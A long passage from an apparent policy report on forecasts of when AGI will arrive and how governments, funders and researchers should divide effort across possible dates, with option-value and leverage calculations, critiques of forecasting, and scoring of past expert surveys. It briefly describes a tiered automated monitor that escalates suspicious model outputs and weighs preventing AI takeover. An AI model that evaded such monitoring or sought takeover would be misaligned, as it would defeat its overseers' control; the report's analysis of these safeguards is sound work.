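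That result requires cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%. If the mathematicians instead cut a 5% risk by 0.1% of its value, to 4.995%, they would save about 400,000 lives in expectation. That is still an enormous return for a small institute, but nobody has measured the 0.1% in either version, so the calculation can't be more reliable than that guess.

Multiplying a risk by eight billion people can also make almost any expense look cheap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, includes a warning that comparing catastrophic harm with the modest cost of precaution can, if taken far enough, justify nearly any level of spending. High stakes are a good reason to prepare, but to decide how much to spend, a finance ministry also needs some idea of how much each measure would reduce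 the danger.

Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI, and he joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried about AI he ought to be. The argument for acting now strongly supports steps like this, since learning more requires few resources but takes time.

The evidence that useful preparation takes years comes mainly from experience. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. The RAND researchers expect governments to also need years of legislative and administrative work to fund more generous unemployment insurance, expand retraining and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. A government that waited for mass job losses before starting this work would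 leave people unprotected when they most needed help.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always delegate these challenges to future AI systems, even if AI will soon do this work better and faster. One reason is timing, since an agreement about who may build a dangerous system is of little use once someone has built it.

A five-year programme started now, however, would not be finished in time if AGI arrived in two years. The RAND researchers admit that many of the preparations they recommend might not mature in time if the earliest credible forecasts are right, and they conclude that governments should begin at once and put the quickest measures first. Long lead times are therefore a reason to start early, but they also make the best project to start depend on when AGI will arrive.

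The claim that the date will stay unclear until it is too late is the least certain, because it is itself a forecast. It resembles the older "no fire alarm" argument, that no single event will convince everyone AGI is close. Some evidence supports the claim, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for expert-level AI did not converge as the dates came closer. The RAND researchers also expect that disagreement may persist until AI's development settles the underlying questions.

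But people do learn along the way, and in autumn 2026 new evidence led several forecasters to move their dates by years. The claim should therefore be weaker than Irving's wording suggests, namely that evidence will arrive gradually and the most convincing evidence will probably arrive late. Even this weaker claim is enough to rule out waiting for proof. A minister persuaded by the November evidence, and by forecasters who think AGI may well arrive before 2028, would have about a year left to prepare.

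The argument supports general preparation much better than it supports a pause. The case for a pause also requires evidence that stopping would reduce the danger and that competitors would stop too. Irving has separately distinguished three levels of action: defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI-driven persuasion; short pauses before especially dangerous training runs; and long, internationally coordinated slowdowns. Defences are the easiest to justify under uncertainty, since a country can build them alone and they are useful no matter when AGI arrives. Irving thinks a slowdown is more achievable than it sounds, because fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could bring about a substantial one. He isn't very worried about the economic cost either, since businesses are still far from making full use of existing models.

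### Planning for the whole range

People who accept the argument still disagree about which dates to prepare for. Ord wants the combined effort of everyone working on AI to cover the whole range of dates. He supports hedging by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little.

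His advice to specialists in AI risk is different. He thinks they already hedge heavily and may even have moved from hedging to betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the community is working on.

Part of his case is that a later AGI would arrive in a very different world. If it came in 2028, the same president would probably be in office and the same companies would probably lead the field. By 2035, the US would be two presidential terms past the current one, a financial crash might have removed today's leading companies, and unemployment might have reached double figures. American export controls, meant to keep advanced chips out of China, might have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. People who warned of imminent danger might have lost their influence after so many years without it.

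Ord concludes that planners should stay open to ideas that couldn't work in today's politics and be less enthusiastic about plans that rely on its details. They should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and avoid statements that would discredit them if AGI came late. He also suggests they spend less time on daily AI news.

He also defends projects that take a long time, such as founding an organisation, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. The example is encouraging, but people tell such stories about projects that succeeded, and a fair estimate would have to include those that failed.

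Ord's clearest calculation concerns writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's schedule and the time readers take to respond. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have:

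expected value = (1 − 0.2) × full value = 0.8 × full value

A book is therefore a better choice than a quick project if its full value is more than 1.25 times as high (1 ÷ 0.8). Ord once thought AGI was too close for him to write another book, but he now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

The result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. Kokotajlo's January 2026 median was almost exactly five years away, so on his figures a book begun then kept only about half its value and had to be twice as good as the quick project. On the November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues (35–65% before 2028), a book begun now keeps at most 35–65% of its value, and probably much less, because it would take until the end of 2031 to finish.

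Ord also discounts work that takes years to produce results because he expects many more people to be working on AI safety and governance later, which makes direct work especially valuable now. This sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Overall, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind chooses its safety research under this uncertainty. One of its starting points is an "uncertain timelines assumption", that many dates are plausible, including early ones. The milestone is an AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues found it plausible that developers would reach it by 2030.

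Shah and colleagues concluded from this that a company needs an "anytime" approach, made up of safety measures it can quickly add to the way it already trains and runs its models. In monitoring, for example, an automated check that uses little compute looks at everything a model produces and passes the most suspicious cases to a check that uses more. They left slower, more fundamental research out of their plan because it might not be ready in time, though they accept that it could bring greater safety benefits, in some cases with more general theoretical guarantees.

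The plan allows for a wide range of dates but gives priority to early ones. This makes sense for a company that might build AGI itself and has to have something ready, but less sense for the field as a whole. If every laboratory sets priorities this way, universities and public funders will have to pay for the slower research.

The RAND researchers apply similar reasoning to governments. (Language models drafted most of their review, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.) They compare AGI with military contingencies, for which planners prepare without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. They recommend plans that are flexible, so a government can change its objectives as circumstances change; adaptive, so it can respond to things nobody anticipated; and robust, so it can withstand shocks.

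The researchers sort policies by whether they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, the tracking of trends and forums for international coordination are worth having whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. The researchers want officials to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them.

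| Policy area | When to act | Which dates to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous capability first appears, before release | The earlier plausible ones |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Continuously | None in particular |
| Jobs and welfare | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using systems built beforehand | A disruption that takes years |

The advice on when to reassess is less settled. The researchers recommend that planners revise any assumption that AGI is distant if concrete triggers are met, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help or automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn against automatic tripwires, because AI had already passed professional examinations and other remarkable thresholds, and no single one changed policy dramatically. A government can follow both pieces of advice by deciding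 in advance when it will hold a review and leaving its response open, although a review does not commit anyone to act.

### Putting most of the effort on early dates

The leading reply to Ord came from the forecaster who gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years. The forecaster agrees that timelines should be wide and that planners should take this into account, but still thinks most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on early dates. One reason is that the forecaster considers early arrival so likely. The other reasons concern leverage, which is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if AGI arrives on a given date.

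- Fewer people will have worked on the problem by an early date, so each person's contribution counts for more.
- An early arrival is riskier, and the forecaster thinks most kinds of work achieve more in riskier situations.
- The world will have changed less, so people can aim their work more accurately.
- People tend to think more concretely and with less bias about the near future.

The forecaster adds that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes later and seldom does much harm, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI comes early. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a related point in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks the safety community has paid too much attention to overly optimistic scenarios, and that focusing on desperate ones is reasonable because much of the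 risk lies there.

Several of these reasons are disputable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts that the earlier scenarios are more neglected and riskier. But a later date gives people time to raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one, which could differ between the three scenarios.

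Two of the researchers estimated that value separately. Each multiplied the chances that, if AI doesn't take over, humanity also avoids an extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, leaves enough influence with people whose values are good enough, and avoids serious failures in working out and combining what people value. One researcher's figures were:

- 2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21
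- 2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27

Under one set of estimates, a future without an AI takeover is worth 29% more if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Under the other, it is worth 54% more (0.068 compared with 0.044). Leaving aside how likely each date is, a person should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario. The researchers think people who already know the field and can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because a large sum is hard to spend well in a year or two, so they should focus on dates closer to 2035. For work that aims to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, the researchers tentatively favour focusing on dates around 2045.

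The researchers admit that these numbers are guesses, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 come out ahead. The observation that leverage depends on the kind of work and on who does it still holds. The forecaster who replied to Ord partly accepts this. The forecaster is most drawn to the counterargument that a large share of effort should go into improving the future, since that work may have more leverage if AGI arrives late.

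There are also exceptions to the claim that safety work planned for an early AGI date remains useful if AGI arrives later. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way. If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but so does the danger it addresses. If developers switch to a fundamentally different method, many of the safety plans would no longer be appropriate. A new method is more likely to appear by 2045 than by 2028, so today's practical safety work is likely to be less useful the later AGI arrives.

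Believing that AGI may arrive soon can also do harm. One reader objected that companies such as Anthropic justify building powerful AI by arguing that AGI may be close and careful people should be at the front. The reader said this brings the danger closer. Another replied that such companies exist to create AGI and would carry on without this justification. That reply is incomplete, because a belief that AGI is coming soon could easily affect whether people work for these companies or fund them.

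### Dividing the effort

Ord's split of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by presidential term (28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the third and 24% for later ones) can show how much each of these assumptions matters. Suppose a planner has 100 units of effort, and each unit goes to a project that helps only if AGI arrives in one particular period. The planner wants to maximise

Σ *p* × *w* × *f*(*x*)

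where, for each period, *p* is the chance of arrival, *w* the leverage, *x* the effort spent, and *f* the way benefits grow with effort.

If benefits are proportional to effort, the planner should put the whole budget into the period with the highest *p* × *w*. With equal leverage, that is the next term, which scores 35 against 28 for the current term. But if leverage is more than 1.25 times as high in the current term as in the next, the whole budget should go to the current term. Nobody can estimate leverage to within 25%, so a small change of opinion can move the whole budget from one term to the other.

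Usually, though, the first few researchers on a problem each achieve more than the hundredth. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit (*f* is a logarithm), the best shares are proportional to *p* × *w*. If doubling the benefit takes four times the effort (*f* is a square root), the best shares are proportional to (*p* × *w*)². The weights in this table are invented, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

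| Leverage in the four periods | Returns to effort | Current term | Next term | Third term | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Logarithm | 28 | 35 | 13 | 24 |
| Equal: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Square root | 28 | 44 | 6 | 21 |
| Higher early: 3, 2, 1, 1 | Logarithm | 44 | 37 | 7 | 13 |
| Higher early: 3, 2, 1, 1 | Square root | 56 | 39 | 1 | 5 |
| Higher late: 1, 1, 2, 3 | Logarithm | 17 | 22 | 16 | 45 |
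| Higher late: 1, 1, 2, 3 | Square root | 10 | 16 | 9 | 66 |

With logarithmic returns, a planner who gives the current term three times the leverage of the distant future still spends a fifth of the budget on the last two periods. With square-root returns, the same planner spends about a twentieth on them. So Ord and his critic could agree on every probability and still disagree about how to divide the budget, because one of them thinks work aimed at early AGI dates is already crowded.

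They are also partly answering different questions. Diminishing returns matter for a whole community, but one person's career hardly changes how crowded a topic is. An individual should work where one more person would currently add most, which depends on what everyone else is doing. If Ord is right that specialists already favour early dates too strongly, the next recruit should probably choose a slower project. One reader of his essay disagreed, saying that a lot of research on problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) implicitly assumes there will be plenty of time, and that hardly any of it explains how to solve those problems if AGI comes soon.

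Transfer between periods has an even larger effect. Suppose work aimed at one period keeps a fraction *t* of its benefit if AGI arrives in a later one, and is useless if AGI arrives earlier. With equal leverage and benefits that grow in step with effort, each unit is worth:

- aimed at the current term: 0.28 + 0.72*t*
- aimed at the next term: 0.35 + 0.37*t*

Focusing on the current term is the better choice if *t* exceeds 0.2, meaning that early-date work keeps more than a fifth of its value. This holds even though the next term is likelier and leverage is the same. The claim about transfer may therefore be the best part of the case for early dates, and it deserves more scrutiny than the reasons about leverage. It fails if early-date work becomes useless after a change of method, or if its supporters lose credibility because of false alarms.

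The probabilities have changed too. Suppose a planner now gives the current term 50%, roughly in line with the November forecasts, and reduces the probabilities for the other periods in proportion. The next term falls to 24%, so leverage there would have to be about twice as high as in the current term to make it the better choice. A planner who trusts the LEAP experts' spring answers would give all the years to 2039 only about 20% combined. To justify concentrating on the current term, that planner would need a very large difference in leverage, or work that transfers well to later periods.

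All these calculations assume that people can prepare for the arrival date but not change it. Irving wants to change it, as does the reader who thought specialists were neglecting early dates. That reader argued that the earlier AGI is due, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first, and so the more valuable it is to delay AGI. A successful pause would move probability from early periods to later ones, which would make every slow project more valuable. If a pause halved Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, his book would keep 90% of its value instead of 80%.

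## The view that uncertainty is a reason to hold back, or to stop relying on forecasts

A pause or a strict licensing law would cost a lot if AGI turned out to be decades away. Some people therefore see the wide range of forecasts as a reason to wait for better evidence. Others think the forecasts are too weak to guide policy. Some campaigners who already want action consider the discussion of dates a distraction.

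### Waiting to learn more

Option value is what someone gains by putting off a costly or irreversible choice until they know more. A government that waits to adopt a rule can avoid the cost if the rule turns out to be unnecessary, but it goes without the rule's protection in the meantime.

An invented example shows when waiting is worth the risk. A safety rule that always works would cost the economy 20 units, and repealing it would recover none of that. The government can adopt the rule now or at a review in four years. With probability *p*, dangerous AGI arrives before the review and does 100 units of harm unless the rule is in force. Otherwise, the government learns at the review whether it needs the rule, and there is an even chance that the rule is needed.

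Adopting the rule now costs 20. The expected cost of waiting is:

100*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 20 = 10 + 90*p*

The first term is the harm from early arrival, and the second is the burden of adopting the rule later in the cases that need it. Waiting stops being the better choice when 10 + 90*p* reaches 20, at *p* = 1/9, or about 11%. At 5%, the total for waiting is only 14.5.

| Version of the example | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if early arrival has a chance |
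|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 + 90*p* | below 11% |
| Only an even chance of learning anything by the review | 15 + 85*p* | below 6% |
| No learning by the review | 20 + 80*p* | never |
| Permanent harm, 100 times as large | 10 + 9,990*p* | below 0.1% |

If the government has learned nothing by the review, it still faces an even chance of 100 units of harm, so it adopts the rule anyway. It has saved nothing by waiting and has gone four years without protection. Waiting is almost as hard to defend when the harm is permanent, because the losses continue through every later period.

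Real forecasts fall on both sides of 11%. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term. The LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039, or roughly 6% for each four years if the chance is spread evenly. (Both figures are for any AGI, so the chance of a dangerous one would be lower.)

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause AI development. He debated this with Kokotajlo in November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an interview by Patel (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. One argument raised for waiting was that people wouldn't yet understand the stakes if a pause began now. A pause might be better designed and last longer once the public had learned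 what it was for.

Erdil's 20% is above the 11% threshold in the example, but a pause would probably cause far larger losses than an ordinary rule. If the loss rises from 20 units to 50, waiting has the smaller expected loss until the chance of early arrival reaches a third. Erdil can therefore consistently take an early explosion seriously and oppose a pause. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

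The best reply to the case for waiting is that it depends on useful evidence appearing before AGI arrives and on people being able to repair any harm, and both assumptions may be wrong. As the previous section described, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that waiting for definitive evidence may carry its own risks. Building AGI could also be the irreversible step, in which case option value favours delaying AGI at least as much as delaying the rule.

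A government can also prepare while it waits. Suppose it spends 2 units on drafting the rule and training inspectors, and can then react fast enough to halve the harm from early arrival. The expected cost becomes 12 + 40*p*, which is the lowest of the three choices when the chance of early arrival is between 4% and 20%. The LEAP experts' rough 6% falls within that range.

### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

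All of this assumes that someone can supply a usable *p*. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt it, at least for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

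One way to estimate the risk of human extinction by AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like it has ever happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The remaining option is personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other, yet the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

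A forecaster's good track record on other questions is weak evidence that their forecasts of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. It would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which forecaster was better.

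Their other, political objection is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and an expert's guess of 10% isn't such a reason. This matters most when the limits burden particular groups, such as companies that depend on freely available models.

Their argument is much weaker against forecasts of dates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a relevant record on them, but complain that the milestones are often too vague or too easy. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought policymakers could learn very little from it. A minister who accepts their reasoning could still use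 a forecast about eight-hour software tasks. AGI itself is a harder case, because it is both a milestone and a unique event.

A reader of the essay gave the most effective reply, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, as they also claimed. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

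Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but a government that follows it still makes decisions that depend on probabilities. In the example above, a government that waits is acting as if *p* were below 11%, even if no one has estimated it. One researcher who models AI risk suggests first working out how high a risk would have to be to justify a given measure. Officials then only have to judge whether the risk is above or below that level, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

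Forecasters can also show how little evidence a number rests on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible sides suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the hidden sides. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

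An expert who gives a 25% chance of AI catastrophe could have solid evidence, with belief and plausibility both at 25%, or hardly any, with belief at 0.1% and plausibility at 99.7%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it. A finance minister could ask the same about an early date for AGI. A huge gap between belief and plausibility would be a good reason to fund research before adopting an expensive rule.

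### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. Their best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform the economy slowly, because firms have to build products and reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense.

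The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, largely accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, since its main techniques are widely known and rivals catch up within months. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then paid access to other companies' models, and perhaps eventually research. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat these restrictions.

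They prefer the way people dealt with computer worms. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders recovered through better software, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

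The option-value example supports part of this view, because a less effective rule gives less reason to act early. If the rule prevents only half of the harm, the chance of early arrival needed to justify acting now rises from 11% to 25%.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. An official who doubts that this will improve could reasonably choose a cruder measure that one agency can carry out alone.

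A deeper reply is that resilience assumes defenders will have time to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and will become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepted that his framework holds only until such a discontinuity. He takes self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October 2026, he was still presenting AI as a normal technology on The Ezra Klein Show (*Intelligence Isn’t Power*).

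Because of that condition, the framework also depends on a forecast of when rapid self-improvement will happen. People who expect it next year have little reason to rely on slow adoption for protection, unlike people who expect it in 2050.

### Who gains from an unclear date

Other critics distrust the forecasts because of who makes them. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes "deep hype" as overpromising about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check the promises. Deep hype can attract money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints.

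An uncertain date is useful to AI companies because AGI can seem close enough that investors must hurry and governments shouldn't get in the way, but far enough away that no company has to deliver it yet. Belsunces Gonçalves compares statements by company leaders, including Sam Altman's remark in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and argues that their shifting dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. The definition of AGI can shift too. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

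The suspicion is fair, since these people profit when others believe them. But one of the paper's own examples weakens its claim about shifting dates. In 2011, Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and his recent forecast for minimal AGI is the same, so his date can't be following funding rounds. A very uncertain forecaster with no financial stake would also say that AGI could be close or far away, because a wide distribution includes both.

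The paper also treats both supporting and opposing regulation as ways for the industry to keep control, so it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory. A direct test would compare the AGI arrival dates company leaders gave before and after funding rounds with those given by forecasters who had no stake in the funding.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, extends the complaint to people who warn of danger. Writing in September, after President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, Sinha argues that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both misdirect public concern. But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Policymakers can sensibly give less weight to company leaders and consult researchers from across the field, some of whom may still say that AGI is close.

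### The technical case for later dates

Some researchers expect AGI later because they think today's methods lack something essential. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about current methods rather than dates, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" could still have expected someone to find a better method within a few years. People often overlook this when they cite the survey as evidence that AGI is far off. The survey also predates all of 2026's results.

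One safety researcher, whose median estimate for AGI's arrival was around 2075, suggested that language models might lack the human ability to form and rework concepts from little experience. When people talk fluently about a branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that they can also apply its ideas in unfamiliar situations. The researcher argued that this inference fails for language models, because their training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and well documented. Models could therefore keep improving on such tasks without acquiring the human ability to learn concepts from little experience.

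If AGI needs a new idea, its arrival also depends on how long it takes to turn that idea into a working system. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in 2024 that his own approach to human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In an online debate, a sceptic pointed out that about four decades passed between early work on backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, and its breakthrough in image recognition. An opponent replied that language models had gone from obscurity to their current importance in about seven years, and that the missing idea might already be in a paper nobody has noticed. The reply makes very high confidence in a late date hard to justify, though it doesn't show that AGI is close.

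Erdil, who has favoured later dates, has moved his forecasts earlier in response to recent progress. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he once expected it to take until 2055–2060 for US economic growth to exceed 5% a year, presumably because of AGI. He thought AI was improving slowly at acting independently, at common sense and at physical tasks, which are easy for people and hard for machines. In 2025 he told Patel that AGI was three decades away. By November 2026 his median forecast for full automation was 2040. These milestones differ, so the exact size of the shift is unclear, but it is plainly large.

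Erdil still disagrees with Kokotajlo about whether AI can drive its own progress. An intelligence explosion in software alone would require AI to make research far more efficient while the supply of computer chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also questions whether strong models will keep accelerating progress on their own, although it predicts at least a year of rapid advances.

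Other sceptics have made checkable predictions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) set out expectations that the two camps shared. Models would probably reach the top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, but they would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The second expectation now fits poorly with the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, who think AI may well match top experts at nearly everything before 2028. If AI is still making basic mistakes at ordinary work in 2029, the case for later dates will look much stronger than it does now.

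### Decisions that don't depend on the date

Some people who want urgent action have also lost patience with timeline forecasts. One leader of a campaign for an indefinite pause argues that people have known for at least two years that the danger is too great and too close. On this view, a plan that changes whenever a new model appears was too fragile to begin with, and a pause would be worth having across a wide range of arrival dates for AGI.

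The campaigner has also watched people abandon promising projects that would do most of their good around 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. These people treat the median forecast as a deadline and forget that many projects do some good before then. Suppose a project produces 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of benefit in its first four years. If AGI arrives after two years, the project will still have produced 3 of its 10 units, so the arrival date matters less for such a project than for Ord's book.

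The strongest objection in the discussion that followed was that most people aren't yet convinced. Careful forecasts have persuaded people in government and elsewhere, who would otherwise have worked on something else, to take AGI seriously. The campaigner replied that forecasts frighten people and invite quibbling about details. Both effects seem plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the audience.

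The case for a pause also depends on the date more than the campaigner allows. If AGI were fifty years away, a pause beginning now would have to last for decades to affect its arrival, and society would lose the benefits of better AI during that time. A useful test is to vary the date over the plausible range, say from 2028 to 2050, and see whether the best choice changes.

| Decision | Does the date change the answer? | Reason |
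|---|---|---|
| Whether to protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks | No | Attackers already exist |
| Whether to require transparency and audits of AI companies | Mostly no | The cost is modest, and both camps support it |
| Which preparations to finish first | Yes | Some would take longer than the time left |
| Whether to adopt a costly rule or a pause now | Yes | The answer depends on the chance of early arrival |
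| Whether to save money or build skills | Often | Skills may lose their value if AI soon replaces most work |

The second row comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They include legal protection for independent safety researchers among the measures that both sides support, and add that the federal government had still taken no concrete action on any of them. Since both sides already support these measures, waiting for more forecasts is not a good reason to delay them.

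The last row is based on Narayanan, who describes people in Silicon Valley rushing to get rich before their skills become worthless. If AI ends up making skilled people more productive, they will have wasted what he considers the best time in history to learn. The opposite mistake is also possible, so this decision does require some view about when AGI will arrive.

Money and staff are limited, so forecasts still affect how much of a measure to carry out and how soon, even if the measure is worthwhile whenever AGI arrives. But most revisions to forecasts are too small to change a decision. In the option-value example, a government that can prepare cheaply should adopt the rule once the chance of early arrival passes 20%. A rise from 6% to 28% would therefore reverse its decision, but a further rise to 50% would not.

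## How well forecasts of AI progress have matched events

A government choosing between a 6% and a 28% chance would want to know which forecasters have been right before. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI's date yet, but AI researchers, superforecasters and company leaders have also made shorter-range predictions about test scores, games, revenue and jobs, and enough of these have come due to compare them with events. Some of the older predictions expected progress too soon and others too late. Since 2022, most forecasters of AI capabilities have underestimated progress, while several well-known figures have predicted changes to working life that didn't happen by the dates they gave.

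### Two surveys, six years apart

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and playing poker well enough to win the World Series. In one version of the question, researchers estimated the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the survey's median answers with the first five and a half years of progress. Levermore judged that AI could do 10 of the tasks by then, and the experts' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.19, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had put every task 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.27), so they had judged the overall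 pace well.

They were less good at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do. Someone who knew only that AI would do 10 of the 32, and so gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21, which is nearly as good. The 0.19 is also inexact, because it depends on one person's view of what AI could do (Levermore thought the true count could be anywhere from 7 to 15) and because Levermore treated any probability between the 10% and 50% marks as 10%.

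In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same list against the year by which the experts had given AI even odds of doing each task. Six tasks came early and six came late. AI had missed the experts' 90% date for only one task, beating the best human players of Angry Birds.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, and this time the experts' forecasts were far too late. By the time Alexander graded them in 2023, AI could do nine of the 32 tasks. All nine came before the experts' median dates, but that means little because the earliest median was 2024. A fairer test uses the dates by which the experts gave each task a 10% chance of being achieved. If the experts had been calibrated, about one task in ten, or roughly three of the 32, would have arrived before that date, but eight already had.

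AI could already do at least three of those tasks when the experts answered the survey. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat top poker professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the median expert in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT could do five more of the tasks, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

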